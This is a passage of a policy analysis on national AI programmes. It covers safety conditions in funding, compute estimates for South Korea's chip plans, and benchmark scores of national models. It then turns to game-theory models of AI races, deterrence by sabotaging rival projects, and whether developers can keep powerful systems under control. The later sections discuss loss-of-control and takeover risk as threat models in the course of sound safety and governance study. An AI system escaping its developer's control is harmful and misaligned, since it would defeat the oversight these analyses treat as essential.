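| China, national AI fund | Frontier support | January 2025 | About 60 billion yuan | Not known |
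| China, local funds' stakes in Zhipu | Frontier support | March 2025 | At least 1.8 billion yuan | Amount paid not known |

The British procurement contracts amount to under 3 per cent of their programme's budget, which is normal for a scheme a few months old. The Korean frontier project and the gigafactories deserve more caution, because each needs further decisions and a lot of private money before anyone can train a model with it. Humain's $3 billion looks like the most certain sum, but it went to a foreign company.

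### Do the funding terms require safety testing?

None of the published terms for these programmes make funding depend on a model passing a safety test. Cohere's promise to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute comes closest, but it does not require the company to submit a model for testing before release, or to delay one that tests badly. The unpublished terms could be stricter.

Canada pays for testing separately. In June 2026 the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised to expand the institute's ability to carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". The government plans to invest C$50 million in the institute, according to Narcity's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*. That is about 3 per cent of what it may invest in Cohere. India's mission has a separate budget for safe and trusted AI, about 0.2 per cent of the total. The UK Sovereign AI Fund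 treats safety as a sector to invest in and looks for companies that sell testing and monitoring.

In the January 2026 evaluation for South Korea's contest, safety was part of one benchmark worth 10 points out of 100, which also covered mathematics, knowledge, reliability and the handling of long documents. A team could therefore lose points for an unsafe model but make them up elsewhere. If there had been a pass mark for safety, a team that failed it could not have compensated with a high score in mathematics.

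General laws may still require developers to test their models. The EU's AI Act requires testing for the largest general-purpose models, whether or not their developers use a public supercomputer. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of compute. China requires a security assessment before a company offers many kinds of chatbot to the public, though much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content. American civilian agencies have to test AI before using it for decisions with serious consequences, but the rule exempts national security systems, which the Pentagon's agreements are for.

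A government that already pays in stages could fairly easily add a test to its funding terms. Canada could make one of Cohere's payments depend on an evaluation by its safety institute, as it already does with jobs and revenue. As of October 2026, South Korea had not published its frontier project's detailed terms, so it could still add this condition to the tender. Setting such a condition on subsidised computing time would be harder, because the developer has often used up the subsidy by the time there is a finished model to test.

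## How close can a national programme come to the frontier?

A government with a few billion dollars can probably train a model about as good as the best ones from a year or so earlier. Matching the newest models is much harder, because the leading companies have far more chips, keep buying more, and spend much of their computing time on research. South Korea offers the best evidence, since its chip plans and the test scores of its teams' models are public.

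### What a frontier model needs

A developer near the frontier needs chips, electricity, data, skilled staff and enough computing time to run many experiments. OpenAI's computing fleet had about 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the fleet's computing capacity was equivalent to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which analysts use as a standard unit. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had the equivalent of about 615,000, the fewest of the five American developers in the estimate.

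Data costs money because much good text is not free to use. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first round of South Korea's contest, the government spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams shared. The new frontier project would spend 800 billion won, or about $590 million.

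Finding staff may be less of an obstacle than it was. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI finds that the number moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head. Recruiting from abroad is still hard. The Korean government offered each team about $1.4 million to hire researchers from overseas, and only Upstage took it.

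Outsiders are most likely to overlook the cost of experiments. Before a developer commits months of computing to a large model, it tests data mixtures, network designs and training methods on smaller ones, and many of these tests fail. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for such work rather than for final training runs. GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop in total, because OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

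Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 flagship, cost about $490 million. A government that budgeted only for a final run could afford the chips but would have to guess how best to use them.

### What 10,000 chips could train

The compute in a training run follows from four numbers:

total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

A chip's peak speed is the most calculations it can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves. It is always below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

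South Korea's frontier project would buy 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁶ operations a second, achieves 40 per cent of that, and runs for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁶ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. NVIDIA publishes three speeds that matter for training, and each gives a different total.

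| Number format | Peak FLOP per second, per chip | Total in 90 days at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

Fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but add rounding errors that can spoil training, so developers mix formats. Press reports tend to give the fastest speed. *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026) did so when the government arranged a separate purchase of 10,000 chips in June.

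The 8-bit figure is a sensible middle choice, though assuming 40 per cent of peak performance may be too optimistic. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit numbers, and its reported chip-hours and tokens imply that it achieved only about 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak. At that rate, Korea's chips would deliver about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any run it knows of. The estimate is rough because xAI's public statements were vague. Korea's planned chips could come close to repeating that 2025 run in a few months, using much less electricity. By Nvidia's figures, 10,000 of them draw about 25 megawatts, or 54 gigawatt-hours over 90 days, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 310 gigawatt-hours for Grok 4.

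Korea's project is not due to start until March 2027, so a 90-day training run could hardly finish before that summer, two years after xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, the largest runs in mid-2027 will use 25 times as much as Grok 4, or about 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Korea's chips would need almost six years to do that much, even at 40 per cent utilisation. With fourfold growth, the low end of Epoch AI's range, a frontier run would still use about 15 times as much compute as Korea's. Epoch AI extrapolates that there may already be around 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

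The calculation leaves out improvements in training methods since 2025, which should now let the same compute produce a better model than Grok 4. But it also overstates the compute available to Korea, because it assumes that every chip is used for the final run for 90 days. The developer would first need many of the chips for experiments and later for serving users.

Only the EU's planned gigafactories are an order of magnitude larger. One with 100,000 Vera Rubin chips could do about 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, a little under half the compute of the frontier run projected for mid-2027. If it opened a year later, that would be less than a tenth of the compute of a frontier run at that time. Japan's national project with Nvidia, which is for robots and other physical machines, falls in between, with 27,500 chips.

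### National budgets beside company spending

Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If the five American companies that own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute account for a similar share of the spending, they spend about $700 billion a year. The Korean government's 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) would equal less than two days of that spending.

This comparison exaggerates the gap in model-building. The companies' spending also pays for buildings and chips that serve existing customers, and for capacity they rent to others. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute does not go to frontier developers.

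OpenAI's computing budget is a fairer comparison. It has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. In 2025 it split its compute roughly equally between research and serving users, so perhaps $25 billion of the 2026 budget is for research and training. South Korea's project would have about $7 billion if private investors match the government's money as planned, which is more than a quarter of that $25 billion. But most of Korea's money would go on a single purchase of chips that have to last several years, while OpenAI's budget covers one year.

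Most other national programmes are much smaller. India's whole AI mission has about $1.25 billion for five years, which is what OpenAI has budgeted for every nine days of compute in 2026.

### How national models score

The most useful common measure is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Version 4.1.1, from August 2026, combined nine tests. Multi-step tasks counted for 34 per cent of the score, coding and scientific reasoning for 24 per cent each, and general ability for 18 per cent, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 싸움은 체급 순이 아니었다… 독파모 성적표 뒤집힌 이유*.

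Edaily lists the first Korean scores, which came out on 13 August. 이's *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배* adds the score of the leading American model, Claude Opus 5. The Chinese scores in the table come from Willison (2026), who reported them four days later. He does not name the version, but his figure for another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, matches the one in the Korean press. Upstage's newer model, Solar Pro 4, appeared later in the month, and Money Today (2026) reported its score on 26 August.

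| Model | Developer | Score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, United States | 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | 53 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu, China | 53 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 52 |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies, South Korea | 47 |
| Solar Pro 4 | Upstage, South Korea | 42 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage, South Korea | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom, South Korea | 35 |
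| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research, South Korea | 31 |
| Main European and Canadian models | Including Mistral and Cohere | Below 31 |

Motif 3 and Solar Pro 4 had the highest scores among models from outside the United States and China. Artificial Analysis therefore gave no more than 42 to any model it had tested by then from India's Sarvam, the UAE's Falcon family or Switzerland's Apertus project, which two public universities lead.

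Mistral has since done better. Its Large 4 model scored 26 on version 5.0.1 of the index, far above Medium 3.5 at 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* (data updated on 26 October). These scores cannot go in the table because the new version uses harder tests. Mistral Small 4, for example, scored 20 on a version 4 index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.3 vs Mistral Small 4*, but only 4 on version 5.0.1.

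The South Korean ministry says the country has narrowed its gap with the leader from 19 points in January to 16 in August. The evidence for this is weak, because the index may have changed between the two dates and the August figure depends on Motif 3, whose developer the ministry eliminated from the contest five days after the scores came out. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, notes that Motif was eliminated despite its strong results on global benchmarks. The ministry also counted expert and user reviews, and the teams finished close together. Without Motif, the best remaining model trailed Claude Opus 5 by 26 points at the time of the decision, and by 21 after Solar Pro 4 came out. Meeting the contest's target of 95 per cent of the best model's performance would have required a score of about 60.

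The scores have other weaknesses. The teams knew that the index would count for 25 of the contest's 100 points, so they could train on similar problems, and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘독파모’ 후발주자 모티프의 이변* reports suspicions that some did. The tests are also mainly in English. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the company measures other languages separately, so excellent Korean or Hindi doesn't raise a model's score. The index is therefore a fair test of general ability but a poor measure of whether a language programme has met its aim.

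### The case that national programmes can catch up

Any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach over time, partly because hardware improves, as the comparison between Vera Rubin and Grok 4's chips suggests, and partly because methods improve. Qwen 3.8 has 27 billion weights and scored only one point below DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. A team that starts late can read what others have published, skip many of their failed experiments, and buy faster chips.

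Ministers like to cite DeepSeek's rise. In December 2024 the company reported that the final training run for its V3 model had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export controls. It estimated that renting them for that run would have cost about $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI had previewed o1 about four months earlier.

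DeepSeek shows that a small, skilled team can come close to the leaders with much less compute in the final run, but the $5.6 million figure is a poor guide for a budget. The company says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments and is based on an assumed rental rate for the chips rather than their purchase price. DeepSeek also grew out of a hedge fund that had bought thousands of chips before the export controls began. It was not a government programme, so a ministry cannot assume that a contest or a grant would produce the same result.

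The Korean contest offers more direct evidence. In the first half of 2026, a team could use 768 Nvidia B200 chips supplied by the government. Under the earlier calculation's assumptions, those chips could do about 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. Motif Technologies, then only about a year and a half old, still scored 47. Kan and colleagues call the contest's budget of about $350 million "a rounding error" beside American spending, but conclude that training a decent model from scratch may be cheaper than most people think.

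Money and size did not determine the ranking either. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion weights and came last of the four August entries, while Motif 3 came first with 314 billion. Segye Ilbo suggests that LG focused so much on making its model large and stable that it had too little time for the later training that teaches a model to use tools and finish tasks.

Open-weight models roughly show how long followers take to catch up. The best American model scored 51 on the index in January 2026, and several Chinese open-weight models had passed that score by August. If the index did not change much over that period, they were about seven months behind. This is encouraging for Chinese developers, but it weakens the case for a Korean national model, because in August anyone could download a small Chinese model that scored five points higher than the best Korean one.

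The frontier could also slow down, which would give national programmes more time. The leading developers' stocks of AI chips have been growing faster than the world's supply, partly because these developers have taken a rising share of it. Epoch AI points out that once they use most of the supply, their growth will depend on how fast chipmakers can expand. With investment already near $1 trillion a year, further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

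### The case that the gap will stay open

A programme that aims to match today's best model will still be behind when it finishes, because better models will have come out by then. South Korea's government seems to accept this, since it hopes only to come close to the best Chinese open models. According to Nam, the ministry had also considered the less ambitious goal of building a mid-tier model.

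Catching up also means growing faster than the leaders for several years. Suppose a national programme starts with a twenty-fifth of a frontier developer's compute, and the developer's compute grows fivefold a year. Even if the programme's compute grew tenfold a year, after three years it would have only about a third of the developer's. Few finance ministries would agree to the budget increases this would require, even with chips getting cheaper.

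A government with enough money may still be unable to buy enough chips. China faces American export controls, and even the UAE's G42 got approval for only about a third of the chips it wanted. Governments also have to compete with American cloud companies for Nvidia's output.

The most worrying argument for followers is that the leaders' better models help them do research faster, which widens their lead. Leading developers use their own models to write code, design experiments and analyse the results. Suppose this doubles the pace of their research, while a national team with older models works one and a half times as fast as before. Each year, the leaders would do two years' worth of work at the old pace and the national team would do a year and a half's worth, so the gap would widen by half a year.

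How far this happens depends on whether the newest models help researchers much more than year-old ones do, and on whether national teams can use the newest ones too. So far they mostly can, as paying customers. Kan and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually stop selling outside developers direct access to their most capable models. Experiments also need chips, however good the model that designs them, and the leaders have more of those too. A shortage of chips could slow everyone's progress, but it would slow a national team sooner.

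The case for following the frontier at a distance seems stronger than the case for catching up. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, but they have a large home market, many engineers and several competing companies. Among the middle powers, only South Korea had a model within 20 points of the leader in August. Song and colleagues argue that most countries do not need to reproduce frontier-scale computing and will gain more from using AI widely. A model that trails by a year may be good enough for a government that wants a fallback, but it may not be for one that wants the strongest tools for cyber defence.

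### Dependence on imported chips

Even a programme that succeeds on all these measures would depend on Nvidia. South Korea's plan for 2030 involves about 260,000 Nvidia chips: 52,000 for the government, 60,000 for Naver's cloud company and 50,000 each for Samsung, SK and Hyundai, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea begins rollout of 10,000 Nvidia GPUs under 260,000-unit plan*. The rule that contestants must train their models from scratch prevents them from using Alibaba's trained components, but it doesn't cover hardware.

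If exports stopped, Korea's existing chips and models would keep working, but the country would lose access to replacement chips and might lose technical support, depending on the contracts. The next training run would have to use the same machines while frontier runs kept growing.

Switching from Nvidia to another supplier is difficult because Nvidia sells whole systems, and engineers write their training software for them. A Vera Rubin system combines seven kinds of Nvidia chip, including those that connect the processors. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wants to reduce this dependence with domestic processors, which the public sector would buy first. The contest's judges gave Upstage credit for working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer. Domestic chips are more likely to help with running models than with training them, because training requires thousands of processors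 to exchange results constantly. TSMC also makes Furiosa's main chip in Taiwan, so using it replaces an American supplier with a Korean designer and a Taiwanese manufacturer.

South Korea has bargaining power because two of its companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, are among the only three large makers of high-bandwidth memory, and each Nvidia Rubin processor needs 288 gigabytes of it. If Washington cut off Korea's supply of Nvidia chips, it would put Nvidia's production at risk. Canada, India and the UAE have no comparable leverage, so a model trained at home on the same chips would leave them more exposed to a cutoff.

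## Is this a race, and what do models of races predict?

In a race, the first to finish takes a prize that everyone else loses. Only the contest between the United States and China for the lead in AI comes close to this, so mathematical models of races apply mainly to those two countries. South Korea, for example, could trail the frontier by a year and still get what it wants from a national model, as long as the model would work if foreign suppliers stopped selling.

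### Three contests

*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, treats the superpowers' contest as "genuinely first-past-the-post". Späth argues that other states can get AI that is good enough for their strategic needs without building a frontier model. In his view, many of them are therefore mistakenly chasing a lead they cannot gain when they could be choosing their suppliers and negotiating better terms. His argument depends on open models continuing to catch up with the frontier within months, and he accepts that this could end if the leading companies learn to stop others from copying their models.

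Middle powers that want to depend less on other countries barely compete with each other, except for chips. A Canadian fallback model is just as valuable to Canada if South Korea has one too, and the two countries could share the cost.

States also compete for investment, and they can easily hurt one another by doing so. Suppose a data centre would bring either of two countries benefits worth 100. Without subsidies, each has an even chance of getting it, which is worth 50. A country that offers a subsidy of 10 wins the project and gains 90, so the other offers 20. The bidding can continue until the company has collected nearly the whole benefit. Both countries would do better to agree on a limit. But the loser misses only one project and can bid for the next, so a minister who calls this a race makes it sound more urgent than it is. Such urgency is justified, if at all, in the contest between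 the United States and China.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Two of its simplest games capture most of the disagreement about the superpowers. In each game, a state can either restrain itself, by developing AI slowly and testing it thoroughly, or race. Each cell gives the state's own payoff first and its rival's second, and higher numbers are better.

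In the prisoner's dilemma, racing pays whatever the rival does:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if neither raced.

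The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The only change is that a state now prefers joint restraint to winning by itself:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state now wants to do what the other does. If the rival restrains itself with probability p, restraint is better when 4p + (1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p), so p must be above a half. If being left behind is worse, with a payoff of 0 instead of 1, p must be above two-thirds.

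Whether a state races depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is and how much it trusts its rival. Suppose a safe victory is worth 10 to a state, joint restraint 7 and a disaster nothing. Racing alone is then worth 10(1 − d), where d is the chance that the hurried system causes a disaster. A state that puts d below 30 per cent prefers to win alone and is in a prisoner's dilemma. A state that puts d somewhat higher is in a stag hunt, where it prefers joint restraint but may still race out of fear. Its trust in its rival, p, matters only in the stag hunt. Inspections that prove a rival's restraint can therefore secure joint restraint in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma an agreement also needs penalties, because a state that knows its rival is holding back still gains by racing.

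Analysts disagree about which game fits. Abraham, Kavner and Moon titled their report for RAND, an American research organisation, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as skilled people. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the common argument that a developer must build AGI because someone worse will build it otherwise. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the contest over superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt, and add that racing would defeat its own purpose. Root (2026), also at RAND, finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that counting the cumulative risks of misuse and loss of control could create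 conditions for cooperation.

The disagreement is mostly about d, which nobody has measured. A government that has never seriously considered losing control of its own system will almost automatically conclude that it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Racing to the precipice

Racing is a yes-or-no choice in both games. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team instead decides how much safety to give up. A team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down one for one, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

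Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its system turns out safe. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore undercuts if

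s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can keep its lead only by staying at or below that level, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for teams with public capabilities, though they do not write out the inequality.

Suppose Δ is 0.3 and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win with 0.2, and would take that chance because the leader's victory is worth nothing to it. The follower has no safety left to give up only when the leader drops to 0.3. The risk of disaster is then 70 per cent. If e is 0.5 instead, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 per cent.

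| Leader's advantage, Δ | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |

The table gives some support to the view that the United States should stay far ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let Washington use part of it to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that he assumed China would not attack first and the American government would prioritize safety. The model has the same weakness, because its leader gains nothing from winning by a wide margin and so uses all of its spare lead for precautions, whereas a real leader might keep going at full speed.

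A third team far behind the leader does not change the risk. With Δ = 0.3 and e = 1, a team 0.8 behind the leader would need a safety level below −0.5 to win, which is impossible. If that team closed to within 0.1, it would become the nearest rival and raise the risk from 70 to 90 per cent. By this reasoning, a Korean or Canadian national model does not affect the superpowers' contest unless it becomes the leader's nearest rival. In August 2026 several Chinese models ranked between the best Korean model and the American leader.

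More teams raise the average risk because the top two are then more likely to finish close together. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and e is 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average risk of 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. They also find, to their own surprise, that knowledge of capabilities can increase the risk. Under the same conditions, two teams that knew neither their own capability nor each other's would run a risk of only 50 per cent.

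The formula is simple because it leaves out so much:

- Nobody can stop, sign an agreement or inspect a rival.
- Each team builds one system, once, so nobody learns from a small accident.
- Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, whereas in reality a national model that came tenth might.
- Safety always costs speed, although a system that reliably follows instructions is also a better product.
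- All the teams dislike one another equally and agree on how bad a disaster would be.
- The loser accepts defeat and does not steal the winner's weights or attack its data centres.

The percentages therefore illustrate how risk responds to Δ and e. They are no estimate of the danger in the actual contest.

### When safer technology raises the risk

Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, can wait until they understand the technology better. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), this second model combines the nuclear arms race, where states weigh power against catastrophe, with the uncertainty and first-mover advantage of a patent race. Stafford and colleagues find that better safety techniques do not always lower the total risk.

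Suppose, for example, that a state can deploy either a bold or a careful version of a new weapon. The bold version wins the contest unless it causes a disaster. The careful version causes a disaster 5 per cent of the time, wins 47.5 per cent of the time and loses 47.5 per cent of the time. A disaster does the state 100 units of harm, and losing does it 60. The careful version's expected harm is 5 + 0.475 × 60 = 33.5. If the bold version causes a disaster 40 per cent of the time, its expected harm is 40, so the state chooses the careful one.

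If researchers then reduce the bold version's risk to 30 per cent, its expected loss falls to 30 and the state switches to it. The chance of a disaster therefore rises from 5 to 30 per cent. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, as when drivers go faster because they have better brakes.

The result reverses between bitter enemies. If losing does 90 units of harm, the careful version's expected harm is about 48, so the state was already using the bold version, and the researchers' work cuts the risk from 40 to 30 per cent. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire where states are still holding back from the most dangerous systems. The size of the improvement also matters, since in the example getting the bold version's risk below 5 per cent would help in either case.

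Stafford and colleagues also find that a close contest can be safer than an uneven one, which Armstrong and colleagues' formula rules out. When rivals are highly hostile, a fairly capable laggard gambles on a version of the technology it barely understands, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A laggard that is weak or could accept losing waits. On this account, US controls on chip exports to China would lower the risk if they left China too far behind to compete, but might raise it if they left China close enough to gamble.

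### A model that treats compute as power

Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty* (June 2026) uses system dynamics, a method for tracing how quantities feed back on one another over time. Its model is based on three assumptions. The first is that all earlier kinds of AI can be grouped under "agentic AI", meaning systems that pursue complex goals by themselves. The second is that these systems become an instrument of national power, so states compete over them. The third is that states may use diplomatic, economic and military means to control who has access to them.

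Clancy and Naugle measure a country's AI power mainly by its total computing speed, and its sovereignty by the share of that speed it controls. They also count the frontier models it has in each generation. In their diagram, growing demand for AI creates a shortage of chips, electricity, water, data or skilled workers, and the government invests to fill the gap. Each input takes a different amount of time to arrive, so a country with plenty of chips can stall for lack of electricity. They expect AI capability to grow quickly, then slow and level off as it meets these limits, though it may grow for longer in a country that can draw on foreign resources.

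A rival can slow a country's AI development by restricting chips, attacking power supplies or stirring up local opposition to data centres. Clancy and Naugle's main example is Iran, which deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. A month later it threatened to destroy OpenAI's Stargate site there. For a middle power, a data centre on home soil is safer from a supplier's decisions but also gives an enemy a target.

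The model cannot show that states are racing, because it assumes that they compete. Clancy and Naugle accept that all three assumptions are open to debate. They have not yet put numbers into the diagram, so it identifies possible pressure points but cannot rank them. It also leaves out improvements in training methods, which is a serious gap because some small models now score almost as well as far larger ones.

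### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal would use the threat of attack to keep any state from winning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for superintelligence that could let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and cyberattacks on the training run, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Knowing this, states would not make the attempt.

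Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that AI projects are already vulnerable enough for a rough version of this deterrence to exist. They want governments to make it more stable, for example by agreeing which actions would provoke which responses and by building large data centres away from cities. They warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that without deterrence officials could come to tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

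The main objection is that a threat to attack a rival's AI programme may not be believable. Rendall and colleagues point out that cyberattacks might not stop a determined programme, and that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. States can count missiles by satellite, but AI capability is hard to measure even inside the laboratory, so a state might not know when its rival had reached the level that would prompt an attack.

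Suppose, to use invented numbers, that sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of working and a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that would mean a loss of 1,000. If a state expects to lose 100 if its rival succeeds, sabotage would prevent a loss of 50 on average but add an average loss of 100 from war, so the state would not attack. If it expects to lose 500, sabotage would prevent an average loss of 250, which is more than the 100 added by the risk of war, so it would attack. The threat of sabotage is therefore believable only once a state is convinced that defeat would be ruinous. Rendall and colleagues accept that states might then risk nuclear war, especially if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

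That makes sabotage a poor way to restrain a contest early on. Later it would be dangerous, because leaders would have little time and uncertain information. Iran's strikes on the Gulf data centres are a poor guide to how a nuclear-armed state would respond, because the UAE has no nuclear weapons.

### Does talk of a race help to create one?

In the stag hunt, a state that believes its rival is racing will race too, even if the belief is false. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) made an early case against race rhetoric for similar reasons. It warned that talk of a race, even without an actual race, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. It suggested presenting AI in ways that would encourage collaboration.

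A state that overestimates a real rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their example is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. Its scientists feared that Germany would build one first, but the Americans continued even after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb.

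Critics think something similar is happening with China. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China's public statements and actions clearly show that it wants to reach superintelligence first. They add that Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China is hard to reconcile with a desperate race. Yet in 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since concluded that people and organisations linked to America created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence.

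These sources are not fully independent, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the study behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work. The companies' lobbying shows that they have a commercial motive, but a claim that helps a company profit can still be true.

The counterargument is that China's AI programmes exist regardless of what Americans say about them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh conceded that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. Since then, China has set up a national AI fund, and its developers have stayed within months of the frontier. Späth considers the superpowers' contest a real struggle for dominance. A government that ignored this to sound less alarming would also be taking a risk.

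China is clearly trying to build very capable AI, but that does not show that it is rushing to build superintelligence or would refuse a limit that also bound the United States. Public statements cannot settle this, because a state that was rushing would have good reason to keep quiet. China's use of its scarce chips would be better evidence, especially if it moved them from companies serving customers to one secret project. Until such signs appear, the United States can protect its developers' model weights and watch Chinese progress closely without announcing a race.

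## Why do states assume that a developer can keep a powerful system under control?

Most governments leave control of a powerful AI system to the company that builds it, and plan as though the company will succeed. This assumption matters because a lead in AI is worth little to a state if its developer cannot control the system. Governments rarely defend the assumption. They usually imply it through what their strategies leave out and whom they make responsible, although President Trump came close to stating it in September 2026.

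### What governments have said

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and warned that people could lose control of AI systems. Trump pushed back three times in three days (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (quoted in WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He also called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to a post on the Drudge Retort news forum (Corky, *Trump Says He Is the Only Guardrail Needed for AI*, 2026).

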